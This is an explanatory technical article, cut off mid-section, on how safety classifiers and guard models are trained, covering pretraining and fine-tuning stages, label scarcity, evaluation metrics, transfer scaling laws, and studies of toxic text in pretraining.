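# Pretraining and Fine-Tuning of Safety Classifiers: How Many Labels Each Stage Saves and How the Two Interact

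## What is a safety classifier, and how is it trained?

A safety classifier is a model that classifies text as allowed or not allowed under a content policy, the written rules and categories that define a violation. Social networks run these classifiers on posts and usually call them moderation models. AI companies run them on a chatbot's inputs and outputs and usually call them guard models. Developers now build almost every safety classifier from a general language model that has already trained on a very large body of text. They train it further on a much smaller set of examples that people have judged against the policy. Each judgement is a label. Labels are the expensive part, so the practical question is how far earlier training can reduce the number a new classifier needs.

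### From post to decision

Suppose someone writes "I will kill you" under a stranger's photograph. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation system, counts that sentence as violence but adds that the same words might be acceptable in fiction.

The classifier splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. The layers of the network mix these lists, so that the numbers for "kill" come to depend on the words around it. A small component at the end, the classification head, reduces the result to a single score, s, which can be any positive or negative number. A standard function then squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

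p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 1.2 gives p ≈ 0.77. The last step is to compare p with a threshold. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 for the harm categories of its small guard model, so the post would count as a violation. At a threshold of 0.9, it would not. The operator has to choose the threshold, which can be changed without changing the model. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed violations.

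Many guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard series, write out a word such as "safe" or "unsafe" instead of using a separate classification head. Flagged text can also be sent for further review instead of being deleted. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using small, fast classifiers to pick out text on sensitive subjects such as self-harm, which a slower reasoning model then examines.

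### The stages of training

In general pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large mixed corpus. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token more probable. Encoders, which process a whole passage at once, typically learn to fill in hidden words instead. Neither method requires anyone to label the text, because the correct words are already in it.

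Safety-relevant pretraining is any training on harmful text or safety judgements before the final stage. Some of it is unplanned. A corpus scraped from the web contains insults, threats and posts from extremist forums, and a model trained to predict such text learns something about harmful language unless the developer has filtered it out. In continued pretraining, which follows general pretraining, the developer deliberately trains the model to predict more text of a chosen kind, such as abusive posts. This still needs no labels, but someone has to find the right text.

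Intermediate training does need labels, but not for the target policy. The developer first trains the model to classify under a related task or policy, then moves to the target. In *Defensive M2S*, for instance, Kim (2026) tuned three finished guard models on 779 labelled conversations each, to catch attacks spread over many turns of a chat. One of the three, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, had already trained on 1.19 million labelled samples. When Kim compressed the conversations into short lists or code-like text, the tuned models caught between 17% and 94% of attacks, depending on the model and the format. Kim did not tune any model that lacked the earlier safety stage, so we cannot tell from this experiment how many labels that stage saved.

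The last stage is fine-tuning, which trains the classifier on labelled examples of the target policy. In the traditional method, as OpenAI describes it, developers curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples, but the classifier never receives the text of the policy, so it has to infer the rules from the labels. The usual training penalty is −log p for a post that breaks the policy and −log(1 − p) for an allowed post. Our threatening post, at p = 0.77, incurs a penalty of 0.26. If the model had given it 0.10, the penalty would be 2.30, and the weights would move much further.

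*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence in a working product. The team, at Google, wanted to catch advertisements that are offensive only beside a particular search, such as a "night out dress" shown to someone searching for a child's graduation outfit. They converted a pretrained Gemini model into an encoder and fine-tuned it on human labels. Those labels included only several thousand specially collected borderline cases, because rating capacity was limited.

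| Stage | Training task | What it consumes |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining | Predict text from a mixed corpus, including whatever harmful text is in it | Unlabelled text, in very large amounts |
| Continued pretraining | Predict text of a chosen kind | Unlabelled text that someone has selected |
| Intermediate training | Classify under a related task or policy | Labels for another task |
| Fine-tuning | Classify under the target policy | Labels for the target policy |

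### How much of the model changes

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, which can mean adjusting 8 billion parameters using perhaps a few thousand examples. It gives the training procedure the most freedom, but it also takes the most memory and makes it easy to fit chance patterns in the sample. Markov and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on unbalanced data can end up flagging anything of the form "X is hateful".

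Parameter-efficient tuning freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the two thin matrices together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the documentation for a current guard model, lists a rank of 16. NVIDIA merged the additions into the original weights after training, so the finished model is no larger than the original.

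To train a linear probe, the developer runs text through a model, records the activations (the numbers that one of its layers produces) and fits a weighted sum to them, leaving the model unchanged. With 4,096 activations there are 4,097 numbers to learn, so a probe can be trained on few labels if the model already represents the distinction the policy makes. A probe needs access to a model's activations, but an ordinary guard model does not. The four guard models tested in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) used only raw text.

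### Why labels for the target policy are scarce

The most obvious reason is that violations are rare. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Annotators sampling at random would have to go through about 250,000 prompts to collect 100 examples of self-harm, and nearly 600,000 to collect 100 hateful threats. Violations are also rare on social media. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the estimated prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 was 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content.

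Kumar and colleagues found that raters lose focus and become inconsistent when almost everything they label is harmless. A partial remedy is active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose what people label next, favouring texts with high scores and texts whose classification is most uncertain. Markov and colleagues found up to 22 times as many violations this way. Active learning requires a passable classifier to begin with, so for some categories they had to start from examples written by GPT-3.

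Some labels also require expertise. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for help in misleading someone, but an annotator without a finance background would probably label the request safe. Domain experts labelled the 2,275 examples in the test set, while three language models labelled the 56,653 training examples by vote, which was far cheaper. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also rely on machine-generated data. Even ordinary categories take work to label. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions to settle borderline cases and rewrote their instructions as disagreements came up.

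The material can also harm the people who label it. NVIDIA told its annotators to skip samples with very graphic images, for their own safety, so human labels will be scarcest for some of the worst content.

Finally, labels go out of date when policies change. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta rewrote its hate-speech rules to permit some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had previously banned. Labels made under the old rules may now be wrong, and the wrong labels are concentrated near the changed boundary between permitted and banned posts, where a classifier most needs guidance. OpenAI notes that a traditional classifier must be retrained whenever the policy changes.

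### Scoring a classifier

Rarity also makes classifiers awkward to score. Take 10,000 posts of which 1%, or 100, violate the policy. That is a realistic order of magnitude: according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter. Suppose a classifier does this:

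| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| Allowed | 120 (false positives) | 9,780 (true negatives) |

Accuracy, the share of all posts judged correctly, is 9,860 out of 10,000, or 98.6%. A program that lets every post through would catch nothing and still have an accuracy of 99%, because almost all the posts are harmless. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when auditing their annotators. The annotators' rate of agreement with the auditors could look excellent simply because most samples were harmless, so the team switched to F1.

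F1 combines two more informative numbers. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are violations, here 80/200 = 0.40. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, here 80/100 = 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / 1.20 ≈ 0.53

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most blatant cases. Meta now publishes its precision in practice, which averaged around 91% on Facebook at the end of June 2026, so about nine in every hundred enforcement actions were mistakes. This figure does not show how many violations Meta missed.

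All of these numbers are measured at a single threshold. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. One that guesses at random scores roughly the share of violations in the data, here 0.01, so 0.55 can be a respectable result for a rare category. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate, the share of allowed posts that the classifier flags. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen allowed post, so random guessing gives 0.5.

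AUROC can make a classifier look better than it is when violations are rare. In the table above, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is only about 1.2% (120/9,900), yet three in five flags are false alarms. AUPRC reflects this problem because it takes precision into account.

F1 has a weakness too, because it depends on the share of violations in the test set. If the same classifier, with the same recall and false-positive rate, is run on a test set where half the posts are violations, precision rises to 0.985 and F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.88. Public benchmarks tend to look more like this second test set than the first. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for comparing guard models in which 57% of the prompts are unsafe. A classifier with an F1 of 0.88 on that benchmark may score much lower on live traffic.

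### Guard models in use in 2026

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, released in June 2026, is a fairly typical current example. It has 4 billion parameters, is built on Google's general-purpose Gemma 3, handles text and images, and was trained on both human and machine-made labels. It also accepts a policy written by the user. AdaGuard, built at the bank Capital One (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), goes further by judging each input against a list of policies supplied at the moment of use. It reached an F1 of 88.2 on policies from categories excluded from its training.

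Models that take the policy as an input reduce the need for labels but don't eliminate it, because they are themselves fine-tuned. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is one such model. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the smaller version judged 43.6% of test items correctly under every policy supplied, compared with 32.1% for the same model before the safety tuning. OpenAI adds that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

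GLiGuard, released in May 2026, is at the small end of the range, with 0.3 billion parameters. It shares its training data, 86,759 samples according to Wu and colleagues, with the older WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters. Across five benchmarks of harmful prompts, GLiGuard averaged an F1 of 87.7 and WildGuard 88.0. The comparison is loose, since the two models differ in design and GLiGuard had some extra machine-made labels. Still, with that many labels, starting from a much smaller model seems to have reduced F1 very little.

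The number of labels used to train current guard models ranges from 10,500 for Google's ShieldGemma to 2.8 million for Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard. Wu and colleagues found one pair of guard models that share a starting model, Qwen3-8B, but differ in the size of their labelled sets. At judging the written reasoning of chatbots, YuFeng-XGuard scored an F1 of 84.3, while Qwen3Guard, trained on 1.19 million samples, scored 75.7. On prompts, both scored about 88. Wu and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than causal, because data quality and training details also differed.

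## How is the number of labels saved by pretraining measured?

To measure how many labels pretraining saves, a researcher has to train guard models with and without it many times, on 100 labels, then 200, then 400 and so on. A single score from each kind of model is not enough to calculate the saving. The researcher then plots score against number of labels, which gives one learning curve for the pretrained models and one for the models that skipped pretraining. Model size, the labelled examples and the test set should be the same for both.

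### Reading two learning curves

These scores are invented. They describe a classifier trained with and without some earlier stage, say continued pretraining on abusive posts.

| Labels | F1 without the earlier stage | F1 with it | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| 800 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 1,600 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
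| 3,200 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 6,400 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Most papers report only the vertical gap, which is the gain in score at a fixed number of labels. The horizontal gap is the difference in the number of labels needed to reach a fixed score. To reach 0.70, the classifier needs 100 labels with the earlier stage and 800 without it, so the label multiplier is 800/100 = 8. At 0.76 the multiplier is 1,600/400 = 4, and at 0.80 it is 2. By 6,400 labels the curves have met and the multiplier is 1.

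The number of labels saved, by contrast, increases at first, from 700 at a score of 0.70 to 1,200 at 0.76 and 1,600 at 0.80. Someone could use the same table to make pretraining look good by quoting the factor of 8, or to make it look weak by quoting the gain of 0.04 at 1,600 labels. A multiplier therefore means little without the score or the number of labels at which it was measured.

*How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?* (Newell and Deng, 2020) uses almost the same measure on synthetic images. Its "utility" is the label multiplier minus one, or n̂/n − 1, where n is the number of labels the pretrained model used and n̂ is the number a model trained from scratch would need to match it. The utility is infinite if the model trained from scratch never reaches the pretrained model's score. In the paper's experiments, the advantage of pretraining usually disappeared while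 the model trained from scratch was still improving, roughly as in the table above.

The horizontal gap is hard to read where a curve is nearly flat. The invented baseline gains only 0.02 between 3,200 and 6,400 labels, so an error of 0.01 in the score shifts the reading by about 1,600 labels. Real curves are this noisy. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. Even with eight random draws of examples at each training size, the point where a curve stopped improving could shift by a whole step, for instance from 170 examples to 350.

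A smooth curve fitted through all the points is steadier. Checkervarty used this one:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the curve's starting score, U is the score it approaches and k sets its steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total gain. The median m was 22 examples for the high-stakes and harmful probes and 164 for the instruction probes. The formula separates two ways an earlier stage can help. It can lower m, which reduces the number of labels needed to reach a given score, or it can raise U. If it raises U, the multiplier grows without limit as the target score approaches the baseline's ceiling.

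Sometimes the curve does not rise steadily. *Cheap Learning* (2024) reports experiments on abuse classification with two small language models, GPT-2 and DistilBERT. With balanced training data, scores were highest at 512 examples and lower at the largest training set sizes. A curve that rises and then falls reaches some scores at two different label counts, which gives two different multipliers for the same score.

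Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, got around this by plotting, at each size, the best score achieved with that many examples or fewer. They then averaged the horizontal gap between the two curves over the range of scores that both reach, dividing the area between the curves by the height of that range. They compared fine-tuning the same RoBERTa model with a written prompt and with a plain classification head, so their numbers don't measure the effect of pretraining, but the method would also work for that. The prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, −424 on a task about word meanings, and 288 ± 242 on a small test of commonsense reasoning.

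Le Scao and Rush's average depends on how the score axis is scaled. When they stretched the axis to emphasise gains near the top, the prompt's advantage grew on some tasks and shrank on others. Stretching the axis doesn't change a multiplier read at a single score, because both curves still cross that score at the same two label counts.

### The transfer scaling law

The best-known attempt to predict the horizontal gap is *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021). The team trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code, some from scratch and others after training on English text. They varied the amount of Python but kept the text corpus the same.

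They call the amount of Python used in fine-tuning D_F, measured in characters. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the extra Python that a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to match the pretrained one. The multiplier is therefore (D_F + D_T)/D_F, or roughly D_T/D_F when D_T is much the larger. Across their experiments with little Python, D_T followed a simple formula:

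D_T = k (D_F)^α (N)^β

N is the number of non-embedding parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k = 1.9 × 10⁴, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, N^0.38 is about 774 and D_F^0.18 is about 9.68, so D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters. Dividing by 300,000 gives a multiplier of about 475. With ten times as much fine-tuning data (3 million characters), the transferred data D_T rises by only about half, to 215 million characters, and the multiplier falls by a factor of 6.6, to about 72.

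A multiplier taken from the formula is accurate only to within a factor of about two. For this same model at 300,000 characters, Hernandez and colleagues read a multiplier of about 1,000 directly off the learning curves, twice what the formula gives. An error of that size at one point is not very surprising, because the formula has to cover models whose sizes differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

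The study also includes a rough analogue of safety-relevant pretraining. In a second set of runs, half of the pretraining corpus was code in other programming languages. The constants became k = 2.1 × 10⁵ and α = 0.096, with β unchanged. For the 40-million-parameter model, these constants give multipliers of about 1,800 at 300,000 characters of Python and 227 at 3 million. Including related material in pretraining therefore raised the multiplier by a factor of 3.8 at the smaller amount and 3.2 at the larger.

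Applying any of these multipliers to a safety classifier would be a mistake, because the experiments involved no labels or classification. The team measured success by the loss, which is the average penalty for predicting the next token of Python badly. Three hundred thousand characters of code contain at least tens of thousands of tokens to predict, while 300 labelled posts contain 300 yes-or-no answers. Python was also the only target, and the team did not tune its training settings for small datasets. The formula holds only while fine-tuning data is scarce. With plenty of it, pretraining harmed the smallest models, an effect the team calls ossification.

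A scaling law that predicts loss may also fail to predict task scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on how well pretraining loss predicts performance on particular tasks and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases.

### Does the multiplier shrink as labels accumulate?

In the text-to-Python experiments it did, and quickly. Later work disagrees.

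Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied the length of pretraining instead of the size of the model. He took 15 checkpoints, saved at different points in the training of one 2.8-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned them on five datasets that ranged from mathematics papers to the genome of a cat. The outcome was again loss. The law he fitted, which he took from earlier research on images, is:

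L(p, f) = (A p^(−α) + G) f^(−β) + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss that no amount of training removes. G is the transfer gap, the part of the bracket that remains however long pretraining lasts. To get a multiplier, set the loss of a pretrained model with f₁ data equal to the loss of an unpretrained model with f₂ data, and solve:

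f₂/f₁ = [(A + G) / (A p^(−α) + G)]^(1/β)

(The version in Barnett's appendix gives a ratio below 1, apparently because of an algebra error.) The right-hand side does not contain f₁, so under this law the multiplier is the same at ten examples as at a thousand. The two studies varied different things, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they can't both be a general guide.

The multiplier also depends strongly on the exponent 1/β. Suppose longer pretraining cuts the removable part of the loss by a fifth. With the values of β that Barnett fitted, that improvement is worth 2.7 times as much fine-tuning data for the cat genome, 6 times as much for a fictional encyclopedia and 44 times as much for the mathematics papers. The multiplier is largest for the mathematics papers because extra fine-tuning data helped very little there, which means a large multiplier can simply reflect a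 flat learning curve.

The most direct test of the 2021 formula on supervised tasks comes from medicine. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) first trained models on heart recordings labelled with six diagnoses, then fine-tuned them on six other tasks. Because the first stage used labels, it resembles intermediate training more than general pretraining. On three tasks close to the original one, the exponent on fine-tuning data was between 1.78 and 2.59. An exponent above 1 means the multiplier grows with more labels. At 1.78, ten times the labels would make it six times larger. On a more distant task, detecting structural heart disease, the exponent was 0.42, so the multiplier shrank with more labels. The exponent on model size was negative throughout, so smaller models saved relatively more, the opposite of what happened with Python. The team estimated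 these exponents from points on smoothed curves, so the exact values are probably unreliable, but the formula's constants clearly do not transfer from one field to another, and even their signs may change.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models*, varied both stages on a larger scale. They trained over a hundred models on signals recorded from hospital patients, then fitted linear probes to predict eight outcomes, such as sepsis, using between 10% and 100% of the labelled patients. They measured performance by AUROC, which is also common for safety classifiers. By their fitted law, a model with 720 million parameters needs 4,986 labelled patients to reach an AUROC of 0.68 after 120,000 hours of pretraining data, and 1,949 after 36.3 million hours. The longer run repeats the same 398,204 hours of recordings about 90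 times. That is a multiplier of 2.6 for 300 times as much pretraining. It is much smaller than the multipliers in the hundreds for Python, but the baseline here already had some pretraining. As in Barnett's law, the multiplier does not depend on the number of labels.

### A two-by-two test for synergy

The multiplier measures how much the earlier stage helps, but not whether the two stages reinforce each other. Testing that requires four scores: with neither stage, with each stage alone, and with both. Here is an invented example with few labels.

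| Few labels | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier stage | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Earlier stage | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The earlier stage alone adds 0.10 and fine-tuning alone adds 0.20. If the gains simply added up, the model with both stages would score 0.80. It scores 0.90, so the interaction is +0.10:

interaction = both − earlier stage only − fine-tuning only + neither = 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.70 + 0.50 = +0.10

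The stages have synergy when the interaction is positive and partly replace each other when it is negative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fine-tuning uses ten times as many labels.

| Ten times the labels | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier stage | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Earlier stage | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The interaction is 0.93 − 0.60 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.05. The earlier stage is the same and still helps, but the two stages together no longer gain more than the sum of their separate gains.

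The negative interaction is partly a ceiling effect. To avoid it, the model with both stages would have needed an AUROC of 0.98. Probes trained on the evaluation data itself reached about 0.98 in Checkervarty's experiments, so even a perfect earlier stage might barely have reached that score. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so once fine-tuning alone scores above 0.90, an earlier stage that adds 0.10 on its own cannot show synergy. Strong baselines therefore make a negative result more likely, whatever happens inside the model.

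The interaction also depends on the choice of scale. In the second example, the earlier stage alone reduces the gap to a perfect score by a fifth, from 0.50 to 0.40. When fine-tuning follows, the earlier stage reduces the gap by about two fifths, from 0.12 to 0.07, so on this relative measure it helps more in combination. Converting the same four scores to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, changes the interaction from −0.05 to +0.19.

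Switching to a different score can also create the appearance of synergy between the two stages. After the earlier stage, a model might rank nearly every violation above nearly every allowed post but give them all probabilities below 0.5. Its AUROC would be excellent, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 would be zero because it flags nothing. A handful of labels could then raise the probabilities without changing the ranking, which would greatly increase F1 and leave AUROC unchanged. Judged by F1, the two stages would seem to strongly reinforce each other, even though fine-tuning had only moved some probabilities above the threshold.

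The position on the learning curve may be the most awkward complication. Suppose the earlier stage always has the same effect as multiplying the number of labels by four, and the learning curve has Checkervarty's shape with L = 0.5, U = 0.9, m = 100 and k = 1 (invented values). The vertical gap between the curves with and without the earlier stage is then 0.08 at 10 labels, 0.13 at 50 and 0.03 at 1,000. The gap grows between 10 and 50 labels, which looks like synergy, and shrinks between 50 and 1,000, which looks like the reverse, although the label multiplier is four throughout.

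Something similar seems to explain the claim by Li, Peng and colleagues that pretraining and labels "reinforce each other". With their constants, their law predicts that longer pretraining of the 720-million-parameter model raises AUROC from 0.606 to 0.631 with 408 labelled patients, and from 0.673 to 0.706 with 4,071. The interaction is +0.008, which is small and only a little larger than the law's typical error of 0.005 on held-out settings. These scores are far below any ceiling, and the multiplier stays at 2.6 throughout. The effect also appears small in their direct measurements on a larger model, where going from 408 patients to 4,071 improved AUROC by between 0.076 and 0.082 at every length of pretraining, so the interaction is at most about 0.006.

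Fitting a formula to the data does not necessarily determine the sign of the interaction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, tried two laws on machine translation. In the additive law, pretraining data and fine-tuning data reduce the loss independently, so the interaction is zero. In the multiplicative law, pretraining helps less as fine-tuning data grows. The average errors on held-out points were nearly equal, at 0.0069 for the additive law and 0.0068 for the multiplicative one. The longest pretraining run was only about three times the shortest, a range too narrow for the laws' predictions to differ much. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, fitted an additive law to error rates in image classification. An additive law has zero interaction by definition, so its good fit is only weak evidence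 that the stages are independent.

The test also needs more repetition than a comparison of two models, because the interaction combines the errors of four scores. If those errors are independent and each score has a standard error of 0.01, the standard error of the interaction is 0.02, and the −0.05 in the invented example would be only 2.5 standard errors from zero.

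## Does reading harmful text in pretraining help a model recognise it?

Reading harmful text in pretraining helps a model recognise it somewhat. In three controlled experiments, language models that had trained on more toxic text were better at telling toxic text from harmless text. The experiments show that exposure gives a model a better representation of toxicity, but they don't show how many labels that representation saves, because none of them varied the number of labels.

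### Taking toxic documents out

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 language models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on a different version of C4, a cleaned crawl of the web from 2019, or the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes books, code and court opinions. Some versions differed in age or writing quality, but the most relevant ones here differed in toxicity.

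The team scored every document from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, and removed those above a threshold. A threshold of 0.95 removed about 2% of C4, and one of 0.3 removed 39%. They also built an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of documents, those scoring below 0.06.

They then fine-tuned each model on the full training sets of three collections. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes that a post implies without stating them. DynaHate contains hate speech that people wrote to fool a classifier, collected over several rounds. Toxigen contains subtle machine-written statements about minority groups. Model size, number of pretraining steps, fine-tuning data and test sets were the same throughout. These are the results for C4, as AUROC multiplied by 100:

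| Documents removed from C4 | Share kept | Social Bias Frames | Toxigen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | – |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2% |

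Stricter filtering of either C4 or the Pile made the models worse at identifying toxicity. On the Pile, the strictest filter lowered performance by 2.7%. On C4, most of the loss was on DynaHate, where the strictest filter lowered the round 4 score by 8.6 points, compared with 0.9 on Toxigen. Perhaps fine-tuning labels are enough to teach a model the more regular kinds of toxicity, while recognising text written to evade a classifier requires wider exposure to how people insult each other. The study didn't test that explanation.

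The benefit of the inverse filter is less certain than the harm from the ordinary one. Longpre and colleagues pretrained only one model per setting. They also list scores for the unfiltered C4 model twice, and the two sets differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames and 1.6 on DynaHate round 3. The inverse filter's average gain of about 1.2 points is smaller than either difference. It was the best of the toxicity filters on every test set, but a filter that ignored toxicity and kept text resembling Wikipedia and books did slightly better, at +1.8%.

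That quality filter gives some evidence that having less text to learn from is not the only reason a filtered model might do worse. Identification improved with the quality filter, which kept only 46% of C4, but fell with the strictest toxicity filter, which kept 61%. A cleaner control would remove the same amount of non-toxic text, as *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) did with a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic. Removing the toxic sentences slightly harmed general performance, and removing as many harmless ones harmed it equally, so the harm came from the smaller corpus. Social bias fell more when the toxic sentences were removed than when the harmless ones were. The experiment did not measure recognition of toxicity, and nobody seems to have run the same control for it.

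Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, one at a time, with these results:

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Change in toxicity identification |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 26.9% | −1.9% |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 6.9% | −1.5% |
| Books | 6.9% | −1.3% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.4% |
| Legal texts | 9.0% | −0.4% |
| PubMed (biomedical articles) | 14.9% | −0.2% |
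| Academic papers | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| Social | 1.2% | +0.1% |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.2% |

Again, the kind of text matters more than the amount. Removing code took out almost three times as much data as removing OpenWeb and did no harm. Web pages and books had the highest concentrations of toxic text, which fits the idea that exposure helps. But they are also the most varied prose in the collection, and removing them also made the models worse at answering ordinary questions, so the table doesn't show how much of the harm came from losing toxic text and how much from losing variety.

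The Social category consists of film subtitles, proceedings of the European Parliament, emails from the energy company Enron, technical chat logs and comments from Hacker News, a technology forum. It contains little of the abuse that a moderation model has to detect, so its figure doesn't show that posts from social networks are useless.

### Adding 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, kept the clean text constant and added toxic text. They first tested their theory of why this should help on a toy model.

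The theory starts from a shortage of space. A model represents many features of text, such as its topic, its language or whether it is an insult, as directions in the space of its activations. There are more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with the direction for, say, informal spelling, then a linear probe for toxicity will also respond to informal spelling and raise false alarms. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

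E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a vector of length 1 that gives a feature's direction. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another feature.

The toy model was a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) with four layers and only four dimensions for its representations. Its training data contained no language. Three artificial processes each generated four distinct sequences, which makes 12 features. With N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement cannot be lower than

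√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

Li and colleagues made one process scarce in the training data, then gradually restored it, training ten models at each step. The scarce process's features were unusually entangled at first. As the process's share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards that of the other features, around 0.8. By analogy, toxicity is a scarce feature in a filtered corpus, and more toxic text should give it a more distinct direction.

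They then trained real language models using the 1-billion-parameter Olmo design. The clean text came from C4 and the toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and often hateful posts. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and trained two models at each level.

Li and colleagues tested how well the models represented toxicity by fitting a linear probe to each of the 384 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They used 8,960 Toxigen texts with human ratings and trained the probes on four fifths of them. The probes were more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none (p = 0.0002). The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points.

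That is a small improvement, but the practical benefit may be larger, because the 4chan model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, and someone building a classifier would choose the best heads instead of an average one. The interval seems to describe variation between heads. Heads in the same model are not independent, so the interval gives little indication of how much the result would change if the team trained both models again.

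Two other checks support the probe results. Li and colleagues looked up the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's direction for toxicity and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. They also asked each model whether Toxigen texts were toxic, with four worked examples in the prompt, and accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan text. This prompting test is the closest any of the three experiments comes to a test with very few labels, although the examples mainly showed the model the answer format.

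The design leaves two other explanations open. The model with the most 4chan text had trained on 28% more tokens than the clean one, and Li and colleagues compared models at equal token counts only on a test of general knowledge. 4chan also differs from C4 in much more than toxicity. Its posts are short, conversational and full of slang, so text from any forum might have helped.

### Learning from toxic text without learning to write it

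Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, while trying to solve another problem. Ordinary pretraining trains a model to predict the next token, so a model trained on abusive text also learns to produce it. Their method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), changes the training loss on high-risk tokens but keeps those tokens in the model's context.

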